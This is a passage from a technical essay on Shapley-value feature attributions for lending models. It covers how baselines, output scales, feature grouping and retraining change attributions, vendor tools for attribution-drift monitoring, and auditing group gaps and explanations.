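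If Δ is an ordinary distance, the score depends on the units. A shift of 4 points gives 0.2, but the same shift measured in thousands of points gives 0.996. An explanation that never changed would score a perfect 1, and some of the best scores went to statistical measures of dependence, which describe a whole dataset and so should change little when one input changes.

Exact attributions can also jump after a small change in the input. Suppose an applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 15, just low enough to avoid the lender's penalty. Compared with the typical customer, income and debt each get an attribution of −20. Another £100 of debt triggers the penalty, and the attributions become −50 and −50.4. This jump is correct, because the model itself treats the two applicants very differently. An auditor can tell whether a jump comes from the model or the computation by rerunning the software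 on the unchanged input, where any change in the attributions comes from the computation.

Explanations from different attribution methods often differ by much more. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Krishna and colleagues called this "the disagreement problem". Hwang and colleagues later showed that even one method's explanations vary somewhat between runs, so a comparison based on single runs may overstate how far two methods differ.

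Better computation can remove only that part. Sarpong and Commey trace many of the disagreements to choices such as the value function and the baseline, and propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report those choices. For the loan applicant, income gets −50 with a single baseline and −25 with the marginal version, and evaluating more coalitions would not narrow that gap.

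## The function explained and the system in use

Exact attributions still describe only the function that the software evaluates. A lending system usually contains more than that function. Code prepares the application data, a model turns them into a score, and a cut-off and some business rules turn the score into a decision. The lender also retrains the model from time to time. Premise 6 (the function that the method explains is the system in use) fails when an attribution leaves out a part of the system that the user's question depends on.

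Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year. The refused applicant moved three months ago, while the typical customer has stayed put for five years. The model doesn't use time at the address, so the attributions for the score are −50 for income, −70 for debt and 0 for time at the address. The lender refuses if the short stay is present, or if the applicant's income and debt are both present. The attributions for the decision are therefore −1/6 for income, −1/6 for debt and −2/3 for time at the address. An applicant who saw only the attributions for the score might pay off the debt, reapply and be refused again.

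Some systems also feed one model's output into another, as when a credit model uses a fraud score. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes a method that passes attributions back through such a series to the original features. The results of a stage-by-stage method, like those of Deep SHAP, can depend on how the calculation is divided into stages. A lender that can run the whole system on altered inputs can avoid this by treating the system as one function.

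### Scores, probabilities and decisions

Even a single model offers several outputs to explain. Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of some outcome. They convert the log-odds to a probability, and somebody then applies a cut-off. Take a model with two yes-or-no features and log-odds of −3 + 4a + b, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1):

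| Output explained | Neither present | a only | b only | Both present | Attribution to a | Attribution to b | b's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.723 | 0.111 | 13% |
| Decision, with a cut-off of 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Each row gives the Shapley values of its own game, so all three sets of attributions satisfy every axiom. Feature b is a null player in the decision game but not in the other two. As with the loan score and the loan decision, linearity doesn't relate the attributions in one row to those in another. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 makes approval require both features and increases b's share of the decision from zero to one half, even though the model is unchanged.

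Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often attributions for the three outputs disagree. They simulated a million cases for a logistic regression with two independent features, whose contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1. The sign of an attribution differed between log-odds and probability in 6% of cases, between probability and decision in 18%, and between log-odds and decision in 22%. The most important feature differed in 4%, 3% and 7% of cases for the same pairs, in the same order.

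The disagreements arise because an attribution for a decision depends on how much a feature's value tells us about the outcome. In one of Kumar and Chandran's examples, a bank accepts applicants whose log-odds are above zero, and an applicant's two features each add 0.1. The first feature varies widely between applicants, while the second rarely adds or subtracts more than 0.1. Acceptance is almost certain once the first value is known, but knowing only the second reveals very little. Each feature gets an attribution of 0.1 for the log-odds, but their formula gives attributions of about 0.49 and 0.01 for the decision.

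Kumar and Chandran advise explaining the output that the bank actually uses, such as the decision for an application or the probability for an estimate of future defaults. This is sensible, but attributions for a decision jump at the cut-off and don't show how far an applicant is from it. When a model is very confident, removing evidence can also change the probability only slightly. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a model with two redundant cues. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. An auditor who wants to know what evidence a model responds to may therefore prefer log-odds, even if the decision is what affects the applicant.

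Choosing log-odds still leaves two possible games. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that one can average the log-odds over the absent features, or average the probabilities and convert the result to log-odds. If the log-odds are 0 for half of the absent features' possible values and 4 for the rest, the first method gives 2 and the second gives 1.05. The SHAP library's documentation lists further options for its tree explainer: "raw", "probability" and "log_loss" outputs. The raw output of a two-class XGBoost classifier is in log-odds. A chart labelled only "SHAP values" could show any of these.

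### How the data are stored

*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves that a smooth, reversible recoding of a feature, such as a change of units, leaves its Shapley value unchanged if the lender adjusts the model to match. The result doesn't cover splitting one feature into several columns, because that adds players to the game.

Lenders often store a category as one column per possible value, which is called one-hot encoding. Suppose every customer either rents or owns a home, and the lender stores this as two columns, "rents" and "owns". The model deducts 60 points from renters with a low income. The applicant rents and has a low income, while the baseline customer owns a home and has a higher income. Training could produce any of these three versions of the penalty:

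| The penalty applies if income is low and | Income | Both housing columns together |
|---|---|---|
| rents = 1 | −30 | −30 |
| rents = 1 and owns = 0 | −20 | −40 |
| rents = 1 or owns = 0 | −40 | −20 |

The three versions give the same output for every real customer. They differ only for customers who both rent and own, or do neither, and the calculation includes those impossible combinations. In the second version, the penalty applies only when the conditions on all three columns are met, so housing gets two thirds of it instead of one half, as happened when the lender recorded two debts separately.

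Amoukou and colleagues write that summing the columns' attributions to get the category's attribution is "generally not justified and false". In their simulation, which used conditional values, the sum often had the wrong sign. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* calls the same practice a "common misconception" for marginal values.

The remedy is to treat all of a category's columns as one player, so that they enter and leave coalitions together. Housing then gets −30 in all three versions. If the lender also wants a number for each column, it can use the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, this is the Shapley value averaged only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. In the second version of the penalty, the Owen values are −30 for income and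 −15 for each housing column.

Grouping also prevents some impossible inputs, such as a ratio that doesn't match the amounts used to calculate it. For this reason, Sudjianto and Burakov treat a borrower's card balance, credit limit and utilisation (the balance divided by the limit) as one block. Different blocks can still be combined in unrealistic ways.

The Owen value has its own uniqueness theorem. According to *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015), it is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry, the null player property, additivity and component symmetry, which requires equal totals for interchangeable groups. But the theorem doesn't specify how to choose the groups. Suppose a refusal requires four features together, including age. Without groups, age gets 1/4 of the refusal. If a vendor groups the other three and leaves age on its own, age gets 1/2.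 If the vendor groups age with two of them, age gets 1/6. The columns that encode one categorical feature clearly belong together, but it's much less obvious whether income, savings and debt do.

Rounding can also change attributions. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped ages into ranges in US census data and retrained a model that predicts income. For some people, age moved as many as 20 places in the feature ranking. The data have only eight features, so the ranking must have counted one-hot columns separately, which gives a feature more places to move. Merging racial categories sometimes reduced race's attribution to nearly zero. Some of these changes are correct, because a model that receives coarser data is a different function. The results for race may also partly reflect the number of race columns, since the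 researchers added up those columns' attributions.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) took a random forest trained on exact ages to predict high incomes and, without changing the model, gave it the midpoint of each person's age range instead. For example, when three ranges each held about a third of the people, the model received 67 as the age of everyone from 44 to 90. Patel ran KernelSHAP for 120 people, with 3, 5 or 10 ranges drawn in two ways.

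Rounding typically changed age's attribution by 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning the software did. The largest typical change was still only about two percentage points of probability. The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, and the top three features usually stayed the same. Rounding therefore matters more to someone who reports the size of age's effect than to someone who reports a short list of features.

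Patel also shows that these attributions are exactly those of the original model when the person's age and the background customers' ages are rounded first. Rounding affects only age, so rounding one of KernelSHAP's mixtures of the person and a background customer gives the same input as rounding both ages before mixing. If the deployed system rounds ages, these attributions describe it correctly, and attributions computed from exact ages don't.

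### Equally accurate models and retraining

A model with log-odds of −2 + 4a makes the same decisions as the earlier one for all four possible inputs. Feature b gets 20% of the log-odds in the earlier model and none in this one. Implementation invariance allows this because the two models compute different log-odds. Their decisions are the same function of the inputs, and the attributions for those decisions agree.

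*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared explanations from four kinds of tree ensemble and logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only test cases for which all five models predicted the same class. Of 93,510 pairs of explanations, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, and 76.8% differed in at least one of the top three features. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. On census data, logistic regression often had sex among its top three features, while XGBoost more often had marital status and occupation. A fairness audit could therefore raise a concern about the use of sex in the logistic regression model but not in the XGBoost model.

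Models that predict the same class can still give different probabilities, as the two small models do. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so the different calculations may explain part of the gap. Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to model type because XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds agreed perfectly, but those models were probably identical, since XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling. Pairs of neural networks, whose training is random, had correlations below 0.5 in 34.4% of cases.

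In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each setting on five datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data or the units that training temporarily switches off. Accurate networks that predicted the same class for the same input had different top features under four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement. Retraining on unchanged data can therefore change the reasons an applicant receives, even if the decision and the overall accuracy stay the same.

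Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, the average correlation between the explanations from several models that agree on a prediction. A high score suggests that a conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of model, which is useful to someone studying the data. The score matters less to an auditor of one deployed model, because attributions for other models don't show how the deployed one works.

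Linearity is useful for comparing two versions of a deployed model. The change in the attributions equals the attributions of the difference between the two models, if the baseline, value function and output scale stay the same. Suppose retraining raises the lender's penalty from 60 to 80 points. The attributions go from −50 and −70 to −60 and −80, so each feature gets half of the extra 20 points. If the lender also replaces the typical customer with one whose income is 30 and debt is 10, the new attributions are 0 and −120. The comparison then mixes a change in the model with a change in the baseline. Refreshing the background sample with new customer data can have the same effect.

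*Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes auditing model updates by explaining what changed between two versions. Sengupta and colleagues extend their stability score to a sequence of retrained models, using the average change in attributions between consecutive versions. A lender that removes a harmful penalty should expect the attributions to change, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault.

### Explaining a simpler stand-in

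Some tools train a simpler model to imitate the deployed one, then explain the simpler model. According to Microsoft, its Responsible AI dashboard does this by training an ensemble of trees with the LightGBM library and explaining it with SHAP's tree explainer. The method works for any kind of model, but the axioms then apply to the simpler model rather than the deployed one.

Developers usually judge a stand-in by its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the original's on a sample of data. Perfect fidelity on real customers doesn't guarantee the right attributions. The three versions of the housing penalty agree for every real customer, so each has perfect fidelity to the others, yet the attribution to housing is −20, −30 or −40 depending on the version.

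*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes stand-ins that match the original on a sample from those that must equal it for every input in a given region. An implementation-invariant attribution method is guaranteed to give the stand-in and the original the same attributions if that region includes every input the method uses. Path-dependent TreeSHAP isn't implementation invariant, so it may give them different attributions.

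An approximate guarantee is also possible. If the stand-in is within 5 points of the original for every mixed input in the Shapley calculation, each coalition's value is also within 5 points. Each contribution is a difference between two such values, so each attribution is within 10 points of the correct one. Developers should therefore measure fidelity on the mixed inputs and report the largest error as well as the average.

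*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) provides evidence that averages can mislead. It studied stand-ins fitted around a single input. The average overstated how closely the stand-in matched the original near that input, because most of the sampled test points were far from it, where the match happened to be closer.

A stand-in can also match the original model closely without capturing what makes it accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that some stand-ins closely matched a neural network but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Explanations of these stand-ins could therefore omit the patterns that justified using a network instead of a linear model.

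### Records that identify the version

Sarpong and Commey designed their reporting checklist for research papers, but the records for a deployed system must also identify the version in use. A lender could store the following with each attribution:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the model and the data-preparation code | Retraining, or new age ranges |
| The output explained, with any cut-off and business rules | Whether b's share is 20%, 13% or 0% |
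| The value function and a copy of the baseline data | A change in the comparison |
| The feature groups | Whether age gets 1/4, 1/2 or 1/6 |
| The algorithm, settings, random seed and software version | A change in the calculation |
| Any stand-in, with its largest error on the mixed inputs | Attributions for a different model |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. Patel computed one from all the split and leaf values in the forest, and checked it again after generating the explanations. The fingerprint stayed the same even though rounding changed the attributions, so a fingerprint of the model alone isn't enough.

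A copy of the baseline data is needed because the choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, a missed payment contributed most to one applicant's poor score when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. When they used people who had passed and had more similar payment histories, the applicant's use of revolving credit contributed most. Software versions matter for a similar reason. According to SHAP's documentation, version 0.47 changed the tree explainer's default handling of absent features.

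An auditor can test these records by running the stored system on an applicant's original data and comparing the result with the output logged at the time. The baseline output plus the attributions should also equal the logged output. A mismatch can reveal an outdated model, the wrong output scale or an undisclosed stand-in. A match doesn't confirm the feature groups, because every grouping gives the same total. To check those, the auditor also has to recompute the attributions.

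## Monitoring deployed models by their attributions

A lender that stores its attributions can also compare them over time. It computes attributions for the training data, repeats the calculation on live applications every day or week, and raises an alarm if the attributions have changed too much. Vendors call this change attribution drift. The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing how the loans turned out. As Google Cloud explains, the true outcome in credit lending or fraud detection may not be known until days, weeks or months after the prediction. Until then, Google's engineers use the distribution of the model's inputs and the attributions those inputs receive as proxies for the model's quality.

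### Vendors' tools and their thresholds

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes the statistic that SageMaker Clarify uses, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from research on search engines. Clarify first combines each feature's attributions over a whole dataset into a single number. It then computes

NDCG = [Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)], with both sums over all ranks i.

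Here fᵢ is the feature in place i of the training ranking, f′ᵢ is the feature in place i of the live ranking, and a is always the feature's attribution in the training data. A score of 1 means the ranking has not changed. Clarify raises an alert if the score is below 0.90.

In AWS's example, a college admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, these become 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, which reverses the ranking. The NDCG is (0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2) / 1.040 = 0.715/1.040 = 0.69, so Clarify raises an alert.

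The live attributions affect this score only through their order. If all three fell to a tenth of their training values, the NDCG would still be 1. If the SAT score and grades swapped places, the NDCG would be 0.93, too high to trigger an alert. Two of the five possible reorderings of these features would trigger no alert.

An alert also gives little help in finding the cause. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, Clarify reports one score for each output label and doesn't name a feature. In the sample alert, a score of 0.76 "exceeds threshold 0.9", although it triggered the alert by falling below the threshold.

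Microsoft uses the same statistic. *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists attribution drift as a preview feature, and Microsoft does not recommend preview features for production workloads. The sample configuration in *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production* sets the threshold at 0.9. The default setup monitors only inputs, predictions and data quality.

Google compares distributions of attributions instead of rankings. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes an alert for each feature whose attributions differ from those in the reference data by more than a set statistical distance. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes two versions of the service, an older one for production use and a newer one in preview.

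| | Amazon SageMaker Clarify | Google Model Monitoring | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The ranking of features | Each feature's distribution of attributions | The ranking of features |
| When it raises an alert | NDCG below 0.90 | Distance above 0.3, by default | NDCG below 0.9, in the sample configuration |
| Reference data | Training data | Training data or earlier live data | Training data |
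| Status in 2026 | Closed to new customers since 30 July | Version 1 generally available, version 2 in preview | Preview |

For customers who leave Clarify, AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends running the SHAP library on a schedule and recording the results alongside other monitoring metrics. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* gives default thresholds for the replacement tools, but only for input drift and predictive quality. The batch monitor, for example, raises an alert when more than 30% of the features drift. Customers who want an attribution alarm have to choose their own threshold.

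### What the axioms contribute

In a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the training average. When the feature's average changes, its average attribution changes by the coefficient times that change. Attribution drift in a linear model is therefore input drift weighted by each feature's coefficient.

Suppose the hypothetical lender's customers become poorer. The share with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 rises from 25% to 40%, and the share with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 falls from 50% to 35%. The other 25% still have an income of 30 and a debt of 10. Average income falls from 35 to 33.5, and average debt rises from 12.5 to 14. Without the 60-point penalty, the model would be linear, and the average attribution would fall by 3 points for income and by 6 for debt.

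With the penalty, the average score falls from 605 to 587. Completeness guarantees that the changes in the average attributions sum to exactly this 18-point fall, even though the model has an interaction. Income accounts for 6.4 points and debt for 11.6. A manager can therefore account for the whole fall, but how the penalty is divided between the features still depends on Shapley's averaging over orders.

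This works only if the lender keeps the original baseline. If it replaces the baseline with the latest month's customers and explains the scores of those same customers, the average attributions sum to zero every month, so their total no longer reflects the fall in scores.

Marginal attributions also prevent some irrelevant alarms, because they are zero for features the model doesn't use. If the lender's applicants become younger on average and the model doesn't use age, an input monitor reports a change, but the marginal attributions for age stay at zero. Conditional attributions don't have this advantage. In Rozenfeld's linear example, the model ignores a feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with the one it uses. If the ignored feature's average rises by one standard deviation, its average attribution rises by 4 points and the other feature's falls by 4 points, although no prediction changes.

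A tool that reduces the attributions to one statistic loses much of this information. As the lender's customers become poorer, the average absolute attribution rises from 17.5 to 18.6 for income and from 30 to 36.4 for debt. Debt still ranks first, so the NDCG is exactly 1, even though the share of applicants refused has risen from 25% to 40%.

Google's default threshold of 0.3 would miss the change too. For numerical inputs, Google uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the lender's attributions, the divergence is about 0.02 for each feature. Even if the share of customers with an income of 30 rose from 50% to 99%, the divergence for income would be only 0.28. Counting refusals would reveal the problem much sooner.

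Measures like this one can also remove the weighting by how much the model uses each feature. Google divides a numerical feature's range into equal intervals and compares the share of values in each. Multiplying every value by the same coefficient stretches the intervals along with the values, so the shares don't change. If the software treats attributions in the same way, a linear model's attributions drift exactly as far as its inputs do for any nonzero coefficient, whether 0.01 or 100. A lender can keep the weighting by monitoring average attributions in points.

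### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) proposed a more sensitive monitoring method in *Explanation Shift*. They train a classifier to distinguish the model's attributions on live data from its attributions on held-out data that resemble the training data. If the classifier does no better than chance, they conclude that the model is treating the live data as before. If it does better, its coefficients show which features' attributions have changed.

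They use completeness to argue that this alarm covers changes in the predictions. Two inputs with different predictions must have different attributions, so the distribution of predictions can't change unless the joint distribution of the attributions changes.

A tool that checks one feature at a time can miss a change in the features' joint distribution. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each equally likely to be +10 or −10. If the two features start to always agree, the distribution of each one's attributions stays the same, but the output is now always +20 or −20, up from half the time.

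Changes in attributions can also cancel out. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a model that correctly predicts an outcome as x₁ + x₂. In training, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the live data, the two ranges swap. With the training data as the baseline, the average attribution rises by 1 for x₁ and falls by 1 for x₂. The distribution of the predictions stays the same, and the model is just as accurate because the outcome is still the sum of the two features. This example is an exception to Google Cloud's advice that large drift in the attributions of the most important features usually indicates large drift in the predictions.

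Mougan and colleagues tested their idea on simulated data. In one experiment, the outcome was the product of two features plus a little noise, and the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases before and after the change, a standard test found no difference in either feature by itself (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). For the SHAP values, the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

Testing the predictions would have worked as well as testing the attributions, because when a model multiplies two independent features with means of zero, the exact marginal attribution of each feature is half the prediction. Mougan and colleagues credit the prediction-based methods with detecting this kind of shift.

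Their next experiment gives better support for monitoring attributions. They added a third feature to the product, so that the outcome was x₁x₂ + x₃. Variation in x₃ partly hid the change in the predictions, but the attributions separated that variation from the contributions of x₁ and x₂. The classifier trained on attributions was more sensitive than the one trained on predictions, and it gave x₃ a coefficient near zero, correctly locating the change in the other two features. Attributions are probably most useful when a shift in a few features is small compared with the normal variation in the output.

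Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They compared its attributions on that data with its attributions on 2018 data from other states and Puerto Rico. Puerto Rico's differed most, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference. A developer could use this result to decide where to look for problems, but it doesn't show that the model was less accurate in Puerto Rico. The researchers say their method can't predict a loss of accuracy.

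### When the outcomes change but the inputs do not

A model can become much less accurate without any change in its attributions. Attributions depend only on the model, the input and the value function, including its baseline. If these stay the same, so do the attributions, even under concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

Suppose the lender has its original mix of customers, and a rise in mortgage rates makes the higher earners more likely to default:

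| Customers | Share | Score | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt | Default rate before | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 10 | 50% | 640 | +17.5 | +17.5 | 2% | 10% |
| Income 30, debt 10 | 25% | 620 | −10 | +25 | 4% | 4% |
| Income 30, debt 20 | 25% | 520 | −25 | −60 | Refused | Refused |

The default rate among approved customers rises from 2.7% to 8%, and the model now ranks the first two groups in the wrong order. But every attribution is the same as before, so the NDCG is 1, every statistical distance is 0, and a classifier can't distinguish the old attributions from the new ones. No axiom could change this, because the axioms concern the model's function, not its accuracy. Monitoring inputs or predictions wouldn't detect the change either.

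The vendors' products separate the two problems. The paper *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* lists concept drift and attribution drift as different things to detect, and Microsoft's performance monitor requires the true outcomes. Microsoft also suggests combining input drift with attribution drift for early warnings of performance problems. Such a warning is a reasonable hint, because a recession, for example, may change both who applies for loans and who repays them, but the absence of a warning isn't evidence that the model is still accurate.

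### Explaining the model's errors

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), the best-known example of monitoring with SHAP, avoids this problem by using the outcomes. It divides the model's error, rather than its prediction, among the features. Suppose a model predicts that an operation will take 100 minutes when no features are present, and the operation actually takes 130. If adding the room number moves the prediction to 120, the squared error falls from 900 to 100, and the room number's attribution is −800. If the hospital has mislabelled the room and the prediction moves to 80 instead, the squared error rises to 2,500 and the attribution is +1,600. A feature whose attributions drift upwards is becoming less helpful to the model.

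Lundberg and colleagues used hospital records of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. They trained a model on the first year and simulated its deployment over the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common kind of software bug. The model's overall error did not visibly change, presumably because the swap affected few procedures, but a plot of the error attributed to room 6 changed clearly when the labels were swapped.

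They also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The error attributed to general anaesthesia spiked briefly because the hospital's records system was misconfigured. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, at first improved the predictions but gradually came to worsen them, because new technology and staffing had changed how long a procedure to treat the disorder took. This second problem is concept drift, which attributions for the predictions may not show.

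The study is good evidence that dividing a model's error among its features can reveal faults that aren't visible in the total. It doesn't show how often such a monitor would raise false alarms. Testing 2,185 features at the usual 5% level would produce about 109 of them in a period when nothing had changed. The error also can't be computed until the outcome is known. A hospital knows the length of an operation the same day, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a customer repays.

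Even when outcomes are known, an increase in a feature's share of the error doesn't show whether the feature's values have changed or its relation to the outcome has. To distinguish these, *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses parts of the process that generates the data as the players instead of features. One part might be the distribution of patients' ages, and another the relation between the features and the outcome. The worth of a coalition is the change in the model's average error when only the parts in that coalition take their new form and the others stay as they were in training.

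For example, take a model that predicts 2x. In training, x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the outcome is 2x plus noise. After deployment, the mean of x rises to 1 and the outcome becomes x plus noise:

| What changes | Increase in average squared error |
|---|---|
| Only the distribution of x | 0 |
| Only the relation between x and the outcome | 1 |
| Both | 2 |

The Shapley values are 0.5 for the distribution of x and 1.5 for the relation. The new distribution does no harm by itself, because the model was right for every x. Its Shapley value is above zero because it doubles the harm done by the new relation.

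Completeness holds for this game, and a part of the process that hasn't changed gets zero attribution. But the method needs outcomes from before and after the change, training data that cover the kinds of cases seen in deployment, and a causal graph. Zhang and colleagues show that the same loss of accuracy can come from a change in x when x affects the outcome, or from a change in the outcome when the outcome affects x. In general, the user can't tell from the data which causal direction is right, and so has to know it already.

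The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from the South. The Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in patients' ages. Adding older patients to the training data closed 36.6% of the gap, and worked better than retraining on the combined data or on the few Southern patients alone. The researchers had created much of the age difference by removing older patients from the Midwestern data. The case therefore shows that the method can find a known cause, but is weaker evidence that it can find causes that arise naturally.

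Zhang and colleagues also tested a shortcut that a monitoring team might use. It finds the features whose distributions have changed, averages their absolute SHAP values on the new data, and scales the averages to sum to the loss of accuracy. In experiments where the researchers knew the true causes, the shortcut gave the wrong answers. It can't assign any of the loss to a change in the relation between the features and the outcome.

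### Comparisons with simpler alarms

Recent work mostly uses attributions alongside other monitors. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts, uses changes in SHAP values to diagnose drift and reports that this guides repairs better than tracking errors alone. *FMMO* (2026) combines SHAP values for tree models with a test for changes in the joint distribution of the inputs and an estimate of the model's performance based on its own confidence. It adds a simpler model of the whole system because averages of individual explanations can hide interactions across a population.

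Neither approach treats an attribution alarm as sufficient. It is hard to find field trials that count how many real losses of accuracy each kind of alarm catches and how many false alarms it raises. Until such trials are available, the difference in computation favours the simpler monitors. A lender can track its refusal rate, average score and input distributions with almost no computation, while SHAP values for a complex model may take hours to compute and vary between runs. The lender could wait to compute attributions until one of these figures changes, then use completeness to divide the change among the features. Retraining the model would require a new reference set.

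To detect concept drift, the lender also has to track whether its loans are repaid. Missed first payments give an indication long before the final outcome is known. But repayment records don't cover the applicants the lender refused. If such applicants became more likely to repay, neither these records nor the attributions would show it, unless the lender approved a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse.

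## Auditing decisions and explaining them as the law requires

Besides monitoring its model, a lender has to justify its decisions to other people. An auditor may ask why one group of applicants scores lower than another, and applicants who are refused credit in the EU and the US have a legal right to some explanation. Lenders often use attributions to answer both auditors and applicants.

### Dividing a gap between two groups

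The hypothetical lender's customers belong to two equally large groups, A and B. The model doesn't use group membership, but the groups differ in income and debt. The attributions below are marginal and use all the customers as the baseline.

| Customers | Score | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 10 | 640 | +17.5 | +17.5 | 70% | 30% |
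| Income 30, debt 10 | 620 | −10 | +25 | 20% | 30% |
| Income 30, debt 20 | 520 | −25 | −60 | 10% | 40% |

The average score is 624 in group A and 586 in group B, a gap of 38 points. The average attribution to income is 15.5 points higher in group A, and the average attribution to debt is 22.5 points higher. These two differences add up to the gap, as they would for any model, as long as both groups share a baseline. Linearity makes the attributions for an average score equal to the averages of the individual attributions, and completeness ensures that the differences between the groups' average attributions add up to the whole gap.

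The same method can attribute a gap in decisions to individual features. The lender approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B. Income accounts for 12.5 percentage points of this 30-point gap, and debt accounts for 17.5.

More than one division can add up to the exact total. If the baseline is the typical customer, with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, income accounts for 17 points of the gap in scores and debt for 21. The total is still 38, but the 60-point penalty is split differently.

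Group membership gets an attribution of zero with either baseline, because the model doesn't use it. Suppose the lender then deducts 50 points for living in a district where 90% of group B and 10% of group A live, although living there is unrelated to whether people repay. The gap in average scores grows from 38 to 78 points. The district accounts for the extra 40, and group membership still gets zero. If living in the district is unrelated to income and debt within each group, the refusal rate rises from 10% to 12% in group A and from 40% to 67% in group B.

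An auditor who checked only the attribution to group membership would miss this. Freiesleben, Meding and König note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that removing protected attributes from a model often fails to prevent discrimination, because other features act as proxies for them. The 40 points attributed to the district are a useful clue, but the auditor also has to know who lives there and needs repayment records to check whether the district helps to predict repayment.

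A non-zero conditional attribution wouldn't be conclusive either. Income and debt differ between the groups, so group membership would have a non-zero attribution even without the district deduction.

Comparing refusal rates reveals the jump from 40% to 67% without any attributions. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used this kind of comparison in its first settlement over AI in hiring, which was for $365,000. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) recounts how the agency examined a tutoring company's hiring decisions across many applicants and showed that the software systematically rejected people over 55.

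### What an outsider can check

Refused applicants and campaign groups rarely have access to a lender's model; they see only decisions and explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether they could detect false explanations by pooling this information.

In this framework, an explanation is a simple rule together with the region of inputs where the rule is supposed to hold. The lender could tell the refused applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below 32 and a debt above 16. That statement is true of the hypothetical lender, and other applicants in the region can test it against the decisions they received. The auditor receives the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people and estimates how often the explanations have too many exceptions.

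The size of the sample depends mostly on the explanations' locality, λ, which is the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region contains one applicant in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 has about ten people who can test the rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations that the method will misjudge at least a third of the time, if the sample is no larger than

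c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants and ε is the larger of the two margins of error that the auditor allows. For small ε, the required sample is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also describe a method that needs a sample of at most about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

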